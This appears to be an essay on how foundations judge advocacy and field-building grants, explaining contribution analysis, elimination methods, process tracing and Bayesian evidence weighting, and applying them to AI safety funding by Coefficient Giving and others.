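# How foundations evaluate advocacy and policy influence, and what their methods can show about AI safety field-building

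## What funders of advocacy and field-building are trying to judge

Advocacy evaluation is the attempt to judge whether money spent on changing laws, policies or public opinion did any good. Foundations that make such grants have to judge this when deciding which ones to renew and which to drop. Funders of field-building face a similar question. Field-building, such as running a course, fellowship or careers service, increases the number, skill or connections of the people working on a problem, rather than addressing the problem itself. Philanthropists now put a lot of money into field-building for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. They want this money to lower the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

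### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

Service programmes are easier to evaluate than advocacy. A food bank can count the people it feeds, and a job-training scheme can compare its trainees with similar people who never enrolled. Foundations, universities and government agencies have developed good tools for evaluating such programmes, including controlled experiments. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt told funders in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that these tools are almost no help with advocacy. Teles is a political scientist, and Schmitt had earlier directed policy and research at the Open Society Institute, a large foundation.

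They compared two American campaigns that came to a head around 2010. Advocates of health care reform had worked for decades, through a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s and several waves of state reform, and had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the effort. The money paid for research at universities and think tanks, coalition-building, and work to encourage television producers to include stories about the uninsured. Foundations also backed roundtables with interests that could block a bill, such as small business. By 2007 funders had set aside tens of millions for grassroots pressure on key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

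Advocates of cap and trade, a policy under which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit, did many of the same things for more than a decade, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a message that reached even children's cartoons, substantial support from big business, and a wide range of well-funded environmental groups united behind one policy.

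Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". They also allow that one side may have campaigned with more skill. Two cases cannot settle which it was, and nobody measured whether the two efforts were equal. Even if luck doesn't explain the whole difference, it seems that a funder looking at the two results could not have told luck from skill. A foundation that graded its grants by whether the bill passed would have rewarded one set of grantees and dropped the other, with little idea whether it was rewarding good work. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview with both men, Teles said that a group whose bill passed may have had a terrible strategy and got lucky. Failure is weak evidence too, because most campaigns fail, including well-designed and well-funded ones.

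Advocacy is hard to judge partly because political results do not arrive in proportion to effort. Little seems to happen for years, and then an opening appears without warning. The 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that kept openly gay people out of the US military, followed a long period of quiet persuasion and litigation. A funder who checked on that work after a typical grant of two or three years would probably have found nothing to report. Even after a law passes, it takes time to see whether it will last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation lasted.

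Advocates also have opponents who learn to counter their tactics. Flooding Congress with phone calls was an effective show of mass support until everyone did it. Strategic litigation was powerful when it was new in the 1970s, but it became less effective as its targets built organisations of their own. A tactic's past record is therefore a poor guide to its next use, and evaluators of advocacy cannot share the hope of service evaluators that a method which worked in one town will work in the next.

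Credit is also hard to assign. Teles and Schmitt hold that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, though many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing a law. The health care law owed something to academics at Dartmouth College who had studied how to contain costs, and to political organisers whose agenda was much broader than health. A group's spending can also benefit other groups. The magazine *The American Prospect* ran a fellowship for young writers and regularly lost them to more prominent employers. Although this was staff turnover for the magazine, it built the field by supplying the wider movement with trained people.

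Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should rely on the trained judgment of well-informed evaluators rather than on metrics. But a funder who accepts their whole diagnosis can excuse any grant with nothing to show by saying that the opening hasn't come yet or that someone else got the benefit. Schmitt seems aware of the danger that funders will fool themselves, and complained to Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification".

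Field-building shares most of these difficulties, but a course has no organised opposition, and the charity that runs it can count graduates much as a food bank counts meals. Later results are harder to judge.

### The basic terms, in one small example

Suppose a charity runs a ten-week course on AI safety. A graduate gets a job at a research organisation and works out a better way to catch AI models deceiving their users. An AI company adopts the method, and the risk of a catastrophe falls a little.

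The course and what the graduate learned are both outputs under the definitions in OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard vocabulary for evaluators of development aid. Outputs include changes in knowledge and skill, and are within the control of the team running the programme. An outcome is a change in what people or institutions outside the programme do, such as the graduate taking the job or the company changing its testing. The impact is the fall in risk at the end of this chain.

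A theory of change is a written account of these steps and, most importantly, the assumptions behind each one. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* criticises many "logic models", a common format for such accounts, for listing activities, outputs and outcomes without explaining how they connect. A proper account for the course would have to state that the graduate could not easily have learned the same things elsewhere, that the research organisation had no equally good applicant, and that AI companies act on research of this kind.

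The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, and it has two parts. The graduate might have entered the field anyway, perhaps a year later. If not, the employer might have hired someone else who did the same research. A charity that asks only its graduates can learn something about the first possibility but almost nothing about the second.

Attribution is the claim that a programme caused a stated amount of a result, such as "the course added three researchers to the field". Contribution is the weaker claim that the programme was one of several causes that together produced the result. For example, a course might have helped someone join the field, along with a friend, a book and a grant. Evaluators of advocacy mostly settle for contribution, for the reasons Teles and Schmitt give. It is usually the more honest claim, but it is also much harder to refute, because almost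 anything a person encountered before getting a job can pass for a contribution unless the evaluator says what evidence would count against it.

Evidence gets thinner at every step along the chain:

| Step | Kind of result | What the charity can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People finish the course | Output | Attendance records show it | Very little |
| They understand the subject | Output | A test before and after | Whether they would have learned it anyway |
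| One takes a job in AI safety | Outcome | A follow-up survey | Whether that person, or someone as good, would have filled the job regardless |
| The new hire produces research that a company uses | Outcome | Publications, interviews with the company | Whether the research is sound, and whether others were about to do it |
| Risk falls | Impact | Nothing directly | Nearly everything |

Suppose 100 people finish the course and 10 take jobs in the field. Three of those 10 would not have done so without the course, and one of the three does research that changes a company's behaviour. The charity can document the 100 who finished and the 10 who took jobs. It has to estimate how many took jobs because of the course, since nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Identifying the one whose research mattered depends on expert opinion about work whose value may not be clear for years.

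### The money, and the argument for spending it

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It calls field-building "capacity-building". Asya Bergal, a member of its capacity-building team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and now has 11 staff. The team's grantees include MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, and many university groups.

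The sums have grown since. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building combined in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of best guesses from public information, puts the next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million for 2025. So if Coefficient Giving misjudges what field-building achieves, few other funders have the money to correct the mistake.

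The case for spending on this scale starts from what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. If a person takes a little time away from direct work to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for a whole career, the person nearly doubles what they achieve over a lifetime.

Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. For the second premise, Bergal relies mainly on the funder's surveys of people in the field and on individual stories. In *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), 80,000 Hours, a careers charity and itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, attempts to estimate the effect of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people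 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

The 10% is an assumption, and may well be a cautious one. Using 1% instead would give 10 careers, and using 50% would give 500. But the calculation stops at careers, two rows above the bottom of the table, and assumes that an extra career in AI safety lowers the risk.

Another worry arises when the people recruited go on to recruit others. Bergal argues that many of the people that research and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building organisations. Ryan Kidd, whose story Bergal collected, went through the MATS pilot programme and now directs MATS. That may be an excellent use of Kidd's talents, but it also adds a stage of recruitment before the research. Each programme can report success by counting the people it passed on to the next,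 so all of them could appear successful for years without anyone checking whether the resulting research makes AI safer.

In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Rohin Shah (2016) worked through this problem for effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety field-building grew. Shah, then an organiser of local groups, was concerned that such chains would overestimate the size of their effect, but did not expect them to lose all contact with their goal. If each of four organisations in a chain overestimates its own effect by half, the errors multiply and the total is about five times too high. Credit can also be counted more than once. In an example with made-up figures, five organisations each spend $1,000 on the same person, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each can truthfully say that the person would not have changed course without it, so each claims a return of two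 to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000.

Shah still wanted most of these organisations to get more money. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the groups' own impact evaluations already discussed such issues, and asked for a detailed argument that the problems were real and not just possible. The request was reasonable, but it put the burden of proof on the sceptics, who did not have the data.

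Field-building could also do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics believe the AI safety field has done net harm so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. 80,000 Hours disagrees, but if the critics are right, every successful recruitment makes matters worse, and a funder who counts recruits would mistake the harm for progress.

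### Evaluations that can only agree

A funder learns something from an evaluation only if it could have come out differently. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group explains that evaluators use the term "hoop test" for a check that can badly damage a claim if it fails but adds little support if it passes. Checking whether any graduates of a course now work in AI safety is a hoop test. Finding none would count heavily against the course, but finding some would add little support for it, because a few would probably have entered the field anyway.

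A self-confirming judgment is an evaluation whose design makes a favourable answer likely whether or not the work did good. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The favourable answer may be true, but the funder can't tell from the evaluation. The bias can come from the sample, the questions, the judges or the standard of success.

The most familiar source of bias is the sample. A charity that surveys people now working in AI safety will not hear from those who took its course and lost interest, or those it put off the subject for good. Bergal acknowledges that the team behind Coefficient Giving's survey found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves.

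The wording of a question can influence people's answers even when it looks neutral. "Which of our programmes helped you most?" prompts people to name a programme. An open question about what shaped someone's career is better, but respondents usually know who is asking, and Bergal concedes that a survey from Coefficient Giving may have primed people to think of things that funder supports.

The people who know enough to assess field-building tend to have benefited from it. Bergal's article closes with supporting comments from four people who do not work on capacity-building: two colleagues at Coefficient Giving and two leaders of Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds. They are well informed, and one of them, Redwood's chief executive Buck Shlegeris, did not fully endorse Bergal's central claim, saying it was unclear how many current hires could found such organisations.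 But a panel like this is sympathetic from the start, and it is hard to assemble a more neutral one in a small field with one dominant funder.

The choice of success standard can determine an evaluation's result before anyone collects data. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It credits much of the rise to field-building but acknowledges that the arrival of powerful language models also drew people in. Because public interest in AI was rising so steeply, the headcount would probably have grown under almost any funding policy. A course could fail a stricter standard, such as whether its graduates do better than applicants it narrowly rejected.

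## Contribution analysis: testing a claim of influence against rival explanations

Contribution analysis is a widely used way to test a claim that a programme contributed to a result. The evaluator writes down how the programme could have led to the result, gathers evidence on each step, and looks for other causes that might explain the result just as well.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked in his country's Office of the Auditor General, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. Nielsen and Lemire trace its history in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026), a review that identified 53 publications on the method. At first Mayne only wanted to help managers get more out of the monitoring data they already had. By 2008 he was presenting the method as a way to evaluate complex programmes when an experiment wasn't possible, and it spread among evaluators after a European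 conference in 2010.

Sightsavers, a charity that works to prevent blindness, turned to contribution analysis after a disappointing evaluation of its advocacy (Sightsavers, 2026). The evaluators had focused only on Sightsavers. They listed some achievements, but staff learned nothing new and got no useful recommendations. Sightsavers blamed the narrow focus, because studying one actor does not explain how a policy changed.

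### Mayne's six steps

The evaluator first settles on a question about cause and effect. In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (2018), Kane and Levine advised funders to choose a specific question that covers a definite period. Funders often want something vaguer. Hopkins warns in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (2021) that a portfolio manager may ask what influence the foundation's work has had, which is too broad for a short study. Mayne also wanted evaluators to ask at this stage whether a contribution was plausible given the programme's size. A small charity's ten-week course on AI safety could well have helped some graduates find jobs, but it could not have caused the growth of the whole field. An evaluator presented with that larger claim could end the analysis at this stage.

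In the second step the evaluator writes a theory of change and lists what could go wrong at each link. For the course, the link between learning the subject and getting a job depends on employers having vacancies and caring about what the course teaches. Mayne divided results into those a programme controls, such as holding the sessions, those it influences directly, such as what its students do, and those it influences only at a distance, such as the behaviour of AI companies. Evaluators should expect to know less about the more distant results. An earlier brief by Kane, Levine and colleagues, also called *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, adds rival explanations to this step. Naming them before seeing the evidence makes it harder to leave out the awkward ones.

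The third step is to gather existing evidence, which should cover the results, the assumptions behind the links, and the other influences. For the charity, this includes its attendance lists and any published research on whether short courses change careers. Kane and Levine suggest starting with the people closest to the advocacy. This is sensible and takes few resources, but the first version of the story will probably be the advocates' own.

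The evaluator then assembles a "contribution story" and criticises it. Some links in the story will have good evidence and others almost none. Nobody would doubt that the course's sessions took place, but a sceptic would ask whether its graduates were heading for AI safety jobs anyway.

Step five is to collect new evidence where the story is weakest. Mayne suggested surveys of experts, case studies, and comparisons between places that ran the programme differently. In policy work, the best witnesses are often the officials the advocates were trying to influence. Kane and Levine recommend interviewing them where possible, but only after considering whether the interview might harm the campaign. An official who hears that a foundation is studying how advocates influenced the ministry may become less willing to meet with them.

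Finally, the evaluator revises the story, and goes back to step four if it still has serious gaps. Kane and Levine want the final version to include evidence for and against the claim. They also recommend cutting details that no longer matter, to make the story "more logically persuasive". Evaluators should be careful with that advice, since a sceptical reader may be most interested in the unresolved details. Kane and Levine's version has a seventh step, in which the advocates use the findings to plan.

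Mayne's steps do not specify how to collect data, so a team that interviewed dozens of officials and a team that telephoned a few grantees could both report having followed them.

### Four conditions for a credible claim

Mayne thought that an evaluator could reasonably infer a contribution under four conditions:

1. The theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people involved agree with it.
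2. The programme carried out its activities.
3. The expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has evidence of this.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they were minor or given them their share of the credit.

TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Mayne's argument that the conclusion is reasonable if evaluators verify the steps and assumptions and account for other major influences. In a later version, summarised by Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne made disproving alternative explanations a separate, fifth condition.

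A programme can meet the first three conditions without influencing the outcome. The AI safety course, for example, might admit only people who have already decided to enter the field. Its theory could be sensible, its sessions could run on time, and its students could learn the material, apply for jobs and get them, even though the course led none of them to enter the field. An evaluator would find this out only by examining other influences.

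A claim of influence therefore depends mostly on the fourth condition, where Mayne asked the least of evaluators. Mayne did not think it realistic for them to do primary research on outside factors, and expected only reasonable efforts to gather the available information and opinion. That may be enough for a manager who wants to improve a programme, but it seems too little for a funder deciding whether to spend millions more on it.

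Mayne allowed for weaker and stronger versions of the analysis. In a vaccination programme, it can be enough to show that nurses gave the injections, because earlier research has established that the vaccine produces immunity. AI safety courses have no comparable research behind them, so showing that the sessions took place is weak evidence that they changed careers, and even weaker evidence that they reduced risk.

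### Contributory causes, and why they have no size

In later work Mayne explained contribution in terms of "causal packages". Suppose a technical degree, the ten-week course and a vacancy at a research organisation are together enough to bring someone into AI safety, but none is enough alone. Without the course this package would fail, so the course is a contributory cause. Another package might also have worked, such as one with a persuasive friend in place of the course. Philosophers call a factor like the course an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a package that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

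A contributory cause can be real and make almost no difference. Perhaps the friend was going to bring up AI safety a month after the course ended. The course did bring the person into the field, but without it the same person would have arrived a month later, so the funder has bought one month of work. Contribution analysis can establish that the course contributed without examining how much difference it made, unless the evaluator treats "it would have happened soon anyway" as a rival explanation.

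Causal packages also help to explain why the method does not normally measure the size of an effect. If the degree, the course and the vacancy were all necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the result. The whole result could therefore be attributed to each, and the facts of the case do not determine a correct way to divide the credit. The same problem arises in Shah's example, where five organisations could each truthfully claim the same career change.

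Ton, Mayne and colleagues tried to address this problem in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (2019). Their example is CDC, the British government's development finance institution, which invests in poorer countries partly to attract private investors. A private investor may go ahead only because CDC has put money in, another public lender has joined, and the government has changed its tax rules. Ton and colleagues think it unreasonable to credit CDC with the whole investment, but suggest that an evaluator can still rank the causes and conclude, for example, that CDC was the most important financial contributor to a change in a given country. Ton and Mayne also explored "contribution scores" for comparing causes. Nielsen and Lemire interpret such work as making numerical estimates possible in some cases.

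Mayne more often told people who asked "how much?" to rephrase the question. Hopkins likewise considers the method unsuitable for questions about return on investment. This is a serious limitation for grantmakers. A funder choosing between two courses that cost the same wants to know which one adds more people to the field, and learning that both contributed doesn't help much.

### The foreign assistance network study

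The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation commissioned a contribution analysis of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition it had supported for years. MFAN presses the US government to make its foreign aid more effective. RK Evaluation & Strategies' *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, a project description by one of the firms involved, reports that a team of three worked closely with MFAN to review its activities from its launch in 2008 to 2016. The team examined four federal policy outcomes in depth and assessed MFAN's other results more broadly.

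The four outcomes were quite different from each other:

- A presidential directive on global development, known as PPD-6. President Obama signed it in 2010, and it was the first of its kind.
- The Global Partnerships Act, an attempt by Howard Berman, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to rewrite the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Congress never passed it.
- The Foreign Aid Transparency and Accountability Act of 2016, which, as GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, explains, requires the president to set guidelines for evaluating foreign aid.
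- Local Solutions, an initiative of the US Agency for International Development to give more money directly to local organisations.

The evaluators were right to include the Global Partnerships Act. A study of three successes could have been criticized for selecting on the outcome, or looking only where the hoped-for result had occurred. They still chose among policies to which MFAN had devoted a lot of effort, so they were not sampling from everything it had tried.

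Kane and Levine, who both worked on the study, write that the team asked separately how, and to what extent, MFAN had contributed to the president issuing the directive, to its content, and to the main changes that followed. Each question has different rival explanations. A new administration might have wanted a development directive whether or not a coalition asked for one, which would undermine the claim that MFAN contributed to the president issuing it. MFAN could still have supplied some of the ideas in it. An evaluator who asked only whether MFAN had "influenced PPD-6" could have found evidence about the wording and reported it as if it also explained the decision to issue the directive.

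The team surveyed and interviewed current and former members of the network and, according to MFAN, outside stakeholders. The responses from outsiders and former members matter most, because these people had less reason to want a favourable answer.

Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, MFAN's co-chairs, summarised the results in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (2017). The evaluators' main finding was that MFAN had helped bring reform principles into the mainstream of debate about foreign aid. They also concluded that members had achieved more together than they would have separately, and that the focus on effectiveness had united an aid community whose parts often worked in isolation. They found that MFAN had fostered support for reform in both parties in Congress, and that many bills on particular kinds of aid now contained language favouring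 reform. They also identified missed opportunities, particularly over congressional directives and presidential initiatives that kept American aid inflexible.

These findings are favourable but general. The evaluators could check the language in the bills by reading them, but they would need other evidence to show who put it there. Members can only guess what they would have achieved separately. The co-chairs' summary also contains no separate verdict on MFAN's part in each of the four outcomes, and no rival explanation that the evaluators considered and rejected. Readers would need a list of rejected rivals to tell whether a claim had been tested or was only plausible.

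Hewlett's study was designed to be more than a formality. It covered a failed bill, drew on people outside the network, and produced some criticism. But the evaluators did it as MFAN prepared for its next phase, and an evaluation with that purpose largely assumes that there should be a next phase. The missed opportunities are additional things MFAN might have done, so they don't cast doubt on its claims about what it did.

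Kane and Levine credit the method with making evaluators look for alternative explanations and so avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. They acknowledge that it takes time and requires diplomacy and access to both advocates and policymakers.

### What evaluators do in practice

Other evaluators have found it hard to test rival explanations as thoroughly as the method requires. Hopkins, who leads work on advocacy evaluation at the consultancy Itad, drew lessons from five studies, each completed within 18 months, of groups of advocacy organisations. The teams never carried out all six steps fully or in order. Nobody raised a hand when Hopkins asked an audience of evaluators and commissioners at a UK Evaluation Society conference whether they had done so.

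Evaluators seem to have the most trouble with step five, the search for new evidence. Hopkins reports that there is rarely enough money to investigate more than a handful of alternative explanations in depth. By then everyone is tired and tempted to accept the claims in the first draft. Sometimes a key witness is unavailable. In one study of a policy change in Germany, the team wanted a member of parliament to verify its findings, but coalition negotiations lasted throughout data collection, and the team had to soften some of its conclusions.

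Hopkins suggests giving one member of the team the job of "bias detector" in each workshop. Another suggestion is to start from the outcome and work backwards. If a country has increased its funding for an issue, the evaluator first asks what might have led to this, such as rivalry with a neighbour that had increased its own funding, and only later asks what the foundation's grantees had to do with it. The evaluator then considers other causes more fairly than if they had started with the campaign and looked for its effects.

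Contribution analysis does not help with the choice of outcome, however. Hopkins describes it as starting from an outcome that has already occurred, which can be an unwelcome one or even the absence of change. If a foundation picks its five biggest successes and asks how its grantees contributed, the evaluator may answer correctly in all five cases and still reveal nothing about the fifty campaigns that failed. *What can we learn from qualitative impact evaluations* (Sharma Waddington et al., 2025) reviewed evaluations of lobbying and advocacy programmes and found a clear bias towards reporting outcomes that the programmes had achieved, even though such programmes try many approaches and many would be expected to fail. Many of the evaluators did not assess the programme's contribution at all, or deal with predictable sources of bias.

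Hopkins recommends showing clients early findings so that evaluators can follow up the leads that interest the client and drop the rest. This saves money on a small budget, but it also gives the client a say in which explanations the evaluators investigate. A client may be less interested in an explanation that makes its grant look unnecessary.

The most recent attempt to set standards is the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026), which grew out of workshops with experienced practitioners. The guidance keeps Mayne's six steps and divides them into building a theory and testing it. In an accompanying article, the group recommends that evaluators work out how the change happened before asking what part the programme played. They should also involve people with different perspectives, including those whom the programme affected,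 and repeat steps as they learn more. The group admits that its own evaluators had used the method too little or inconsistently.

The World Bank group wants evaluators to move back and forth between theory, evidence and alternative explanations, refining the initial theory of change until it becomes an "explanation of change", rather than treat it as a hypothesis to test. This flexibility is useful because advocates change their plans when an opening appears, and an evaluator who held them to the original theory might reject a campaign that had worked by another route. But if evaluators keep adjusting a theory until it fits the evidence, the fit proves very little. They need to test the revised theory against evidence they did not use to revise it, and Hopkins's teams ran short of time and money at this stage.

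Evaluators have developed several ways to make the testing more visible. Nielsen and Lemire describe tables in which the evaluator records, for each causal link, every source of evidence, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. If a table contains no refuting evidence, readers have reason to wonder how hard the team looked for it. Ton and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep searching for contrary cases and avoid forcing participants to agree on a single model. But thorough work takes a lot of resources. Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, two experienced practitioners quoted by Nielsen and Lemire, warned in 2012 that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions.

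### Eliminating the other suspects

The American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton used a more direct approach in a study published in 2008. Foundations had funded a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision, and Patton's team assessed whether it had worked, using what the philosopher Michael Scriven called the General Elimination Method. The evaluator starts with the effect, lists everything that could have caused it, and rules out the causes that conflict with the facts. BetterEvaluation's *Advocacy impact evaluation*, a summary of Patton's article, also refers to a forensic or "modus operandi" approach. The evaluator looks for the particular traces that each possible cause would have left, as a detective recognises a burglar by characteristic habits.

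Checking the timing is one of the simplest ways to rule out an explanation. If a change occurred before a supposed cause was in place, the evaluator can discard that cause. Ton and colleagues call this check "chronicle consistency". In a court case, an evaluator might find that a judge had taken the same position in an opinion written years before the campaign began. The campaign could hardly have first persuaded that judge, though it might have affected how the judge argued the point.

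Patton described the campaign as highly successful and well documented but did not name the case, because the people involved did not want the story told and Patton's team followed the principle of doing no harm. Patton wrote that this was the first time in nearly 40 years of practice that the people behind such a success had wanted to keep it private. The secrecy is understandable, since publicity about a campaign to sway the Supreme Court could damage the campaigners and perhaps the ruling. But readers cannot check which rival causes the team considered or why it dismissed them, so they have to take the favourable verdict largely on trust.

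Elimination has two more general weaknesses. It works only if the evaluator's list includes the true cause, which is hard to ensure for a Supreme Court decision because the justices deliberate in private. It also treats causes as mutually exclusive, but a policy change may have a dozen causes, and evidence that one of them contributed does not rule out the others.

### Process tracing

Process tracing, a method from political science, lets an evaluator weigh evidence without having to accept or reject each explanation outright. The evaluator asks what traces a cause would have left in the particular case, then looks for them. Beach and Raimondo, in a methods paper for the World Bank, consider the method uniquely suited to assessing a programme's contribution.

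Ton and colleagues reproduce a standard classification of tests. A smoking-gun test is the reverse of a hoop test, in that passing it nearly confirms a claim but failing it barely weakens the claim. Finding a murder suspect standing over the body with the weapon is close to proof of guilt, but most murderers are never found this way, so not finding a suspect there is only weak evidence of innocence. A "straw in the wind" test shifts the odds slightly in either direction. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm the claim if passed and rule it out if failed, but evaluators seldom have one.

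Evidence can be surprisingly hard to classify. Ton and colleagues call hoop tests the most common kind and give the example of investors who mention CDC's earlier investments as a reason for making their own. But they also point out that many firms would not mention CDC even if it had helped them, because it often invests through banks and other intermediaries. An investor's failure to mention CDC would therefore barely weaken the claim, so this is not really a hoop test. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

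In 2014 Mayne and Barbara Befani proposed combining contribution analysis with process tracing and expressing confidence as a probability. Later authors called a version of this "contribution tracing". The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the claim seemed before the evaluator saw the evidence. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evaluator converts the posterior odds back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

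In an invented example, a fellowship claims that someone would not now be working in AI safety without it. The evaluator starts by assigning a 50% probability that the claim is true.

The first piece of evidence is a grateful testimonial from the fellow. The chance of getting one is 0.95 if the claim is true and still 0.80 if it is false, because people tend to thank a programme that taught and paid them, whether or not it changed their plans. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. This moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.19:1 and raises the probability from 50% to 54%.

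Now suppose that, instead of the testimonial, the evaluator finds a dated document showing a changed plan, such as an email from the last week of the fellowship in which the fellow turns down a bank job they had accepted two months earlier and gives the fellowship as the reason. Most people leave no such record, so the chance of finding one is only 0.30 if the claim is true, compared with 0.02 if it is false. The ratio is 15, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 94%.

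The evaluator may instead look for a record that ought to exist and fail to find it. Suppose the fellowship's staff say that they introduced the fellow to a future employer by email, and that they keep copies of all such introductions. The chance that the record is missing is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. The ratio is one twelfth, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 8%.

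The same assumed figures also give the result of each search if it had gone the other way:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability of the claim if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful testimonial | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Dated document showing a changed plan | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
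| Record that should exist | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% | 8% |

A refusal by the fellow to give a testimonial would be much more informative than the testimonial is, as with any evidence that a programme can nearly always produce. Collecting such evidence will usually make an evaluator very slightly more confident in the claim of influence, and this has to be balanced by a small chance of becoming much less confident. If no possible finding would lower the probability of the claim, then none should raise it. A funder can apply this rule without arithmetic by asking, before an evaluation begins, which findings would make the grant look worse.

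Evaluators can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios. With the testimonial, the dated document and the missing record together, the odds are about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. This works only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one piece wouldn't help us predict the others. If ten colleagues vouched for the fellow's story, multiplying ten ratios of 1.19 would bring the probability to 85%. But if all ten heard the story from the fellow, the evaluator should count them as one weak piece of evidence. Confirmation from somebody who knows the facts independently would be stronger evidence.

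### Who chooses the probabilities

The evaluator chooses these numbers, perhaps after talking to the funder or the programme, and the formula guarantees only that the conclusion follows from them. An evaluator who thinks people rarely thank a programme that didn't change their career might estimate a 0.30 chance of getting the testimonial if the claim is false, instead of the example's 0.80. The same testimonial then raises the probability that the claim is true to 76%. When a record is missing, staff can explain that their filing was poor. If the evaluator accepts this and raises the chance of a missing record under a true claim from 0.05 to 0.50, the probability falls only to 45%, so evidence that would have seriously damaged the claim barely weakens it.

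The starting point matters too, even when people reason correctly. Someone who begins 80% sure of the claim will be 98% sure after seeing the dated document, while a sceptic who begins at 10% will reach a little over 60%. Strong evidence brings them closer together, but testimonials alone would leave them about as far apart as they started.

Bias can therefore re-enter through the inputs, and the percentage may make the result look more objective than a plain narrative. The numbers are still worth writing down because a reader can see that a conclusion depends on the figure of 0.30, disagree with it, and redo the calculation, which isn't possible with a sentence like "the fellowship played an important role". It would help if evaluators fixed their probabilities before looking at the evidence, and if someone with no stake in the programme estimated how likely each piece of evidence would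 be if the claim were false.

Evaluators can estimate some of these figures from evidence. A fellowship will usually have admitted a few people who had accepted AI safety jobs before it began, so it cannot have moved them into the field. If eight out of ten of them still credit the fellowship with their careers, the evaluator has a rough estimate of how often such testimonials appear when the claim is false.

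### Contribution analysis in AI safety

No AI safety funder or grantee appears to have published an evaluation that uses contribution analysis by name. Funders in the field do collect some of the same evidence, such as the surveys and personal stories Bergal relies on. But no evaluator seems to have set out rival explanations for a particular career or policy change and reported which ones the evidence could not rule out, a step that can weaken a programme's claim of influence.

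A funder could reasonably decline to do this for every grant. The studies that Hopkins describes took between 6 and 18 months each, and Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team is small for the amount of money it gives away. But a funder could pick twenty careers at random from all those that its grantees claim to have changed, and pay an outside evaluator to trace each one. Random selection would prevent grantees from putting forward their best stories, and twenty cases would be enough to show whether most of the claims hold up or hardly any do.

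Field-building programmes may also be easier to study in this way than campaigns to change a law. Legislators and judges have reasons to hide what influenced them, and some of the best evidence stays private. Fellowships and courses usually require a dated application. If the form includes a question about what applicants will do if rejected, the evaluator has a record of their alternative plans from before the programme could have changed them. Applicants may shade their answers to please the selectors, perhaps by exaggerating their commitment to AI safety. That would make the programme look less influential than it was, but funders are more likely to make the opposite mistake.

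## Outcome harvesting: collecting changes first and tracing them back

Outcome harvesting is a way of finding outcomes, whereas contribution analysis begins with one that somebody has already chosen to explain. An evaluator asks what has changed among the people and institutions a programme hoped to influence, describes each change precisely enough for an outsider to check, and then works backwards to see whether the programme contributed to it.

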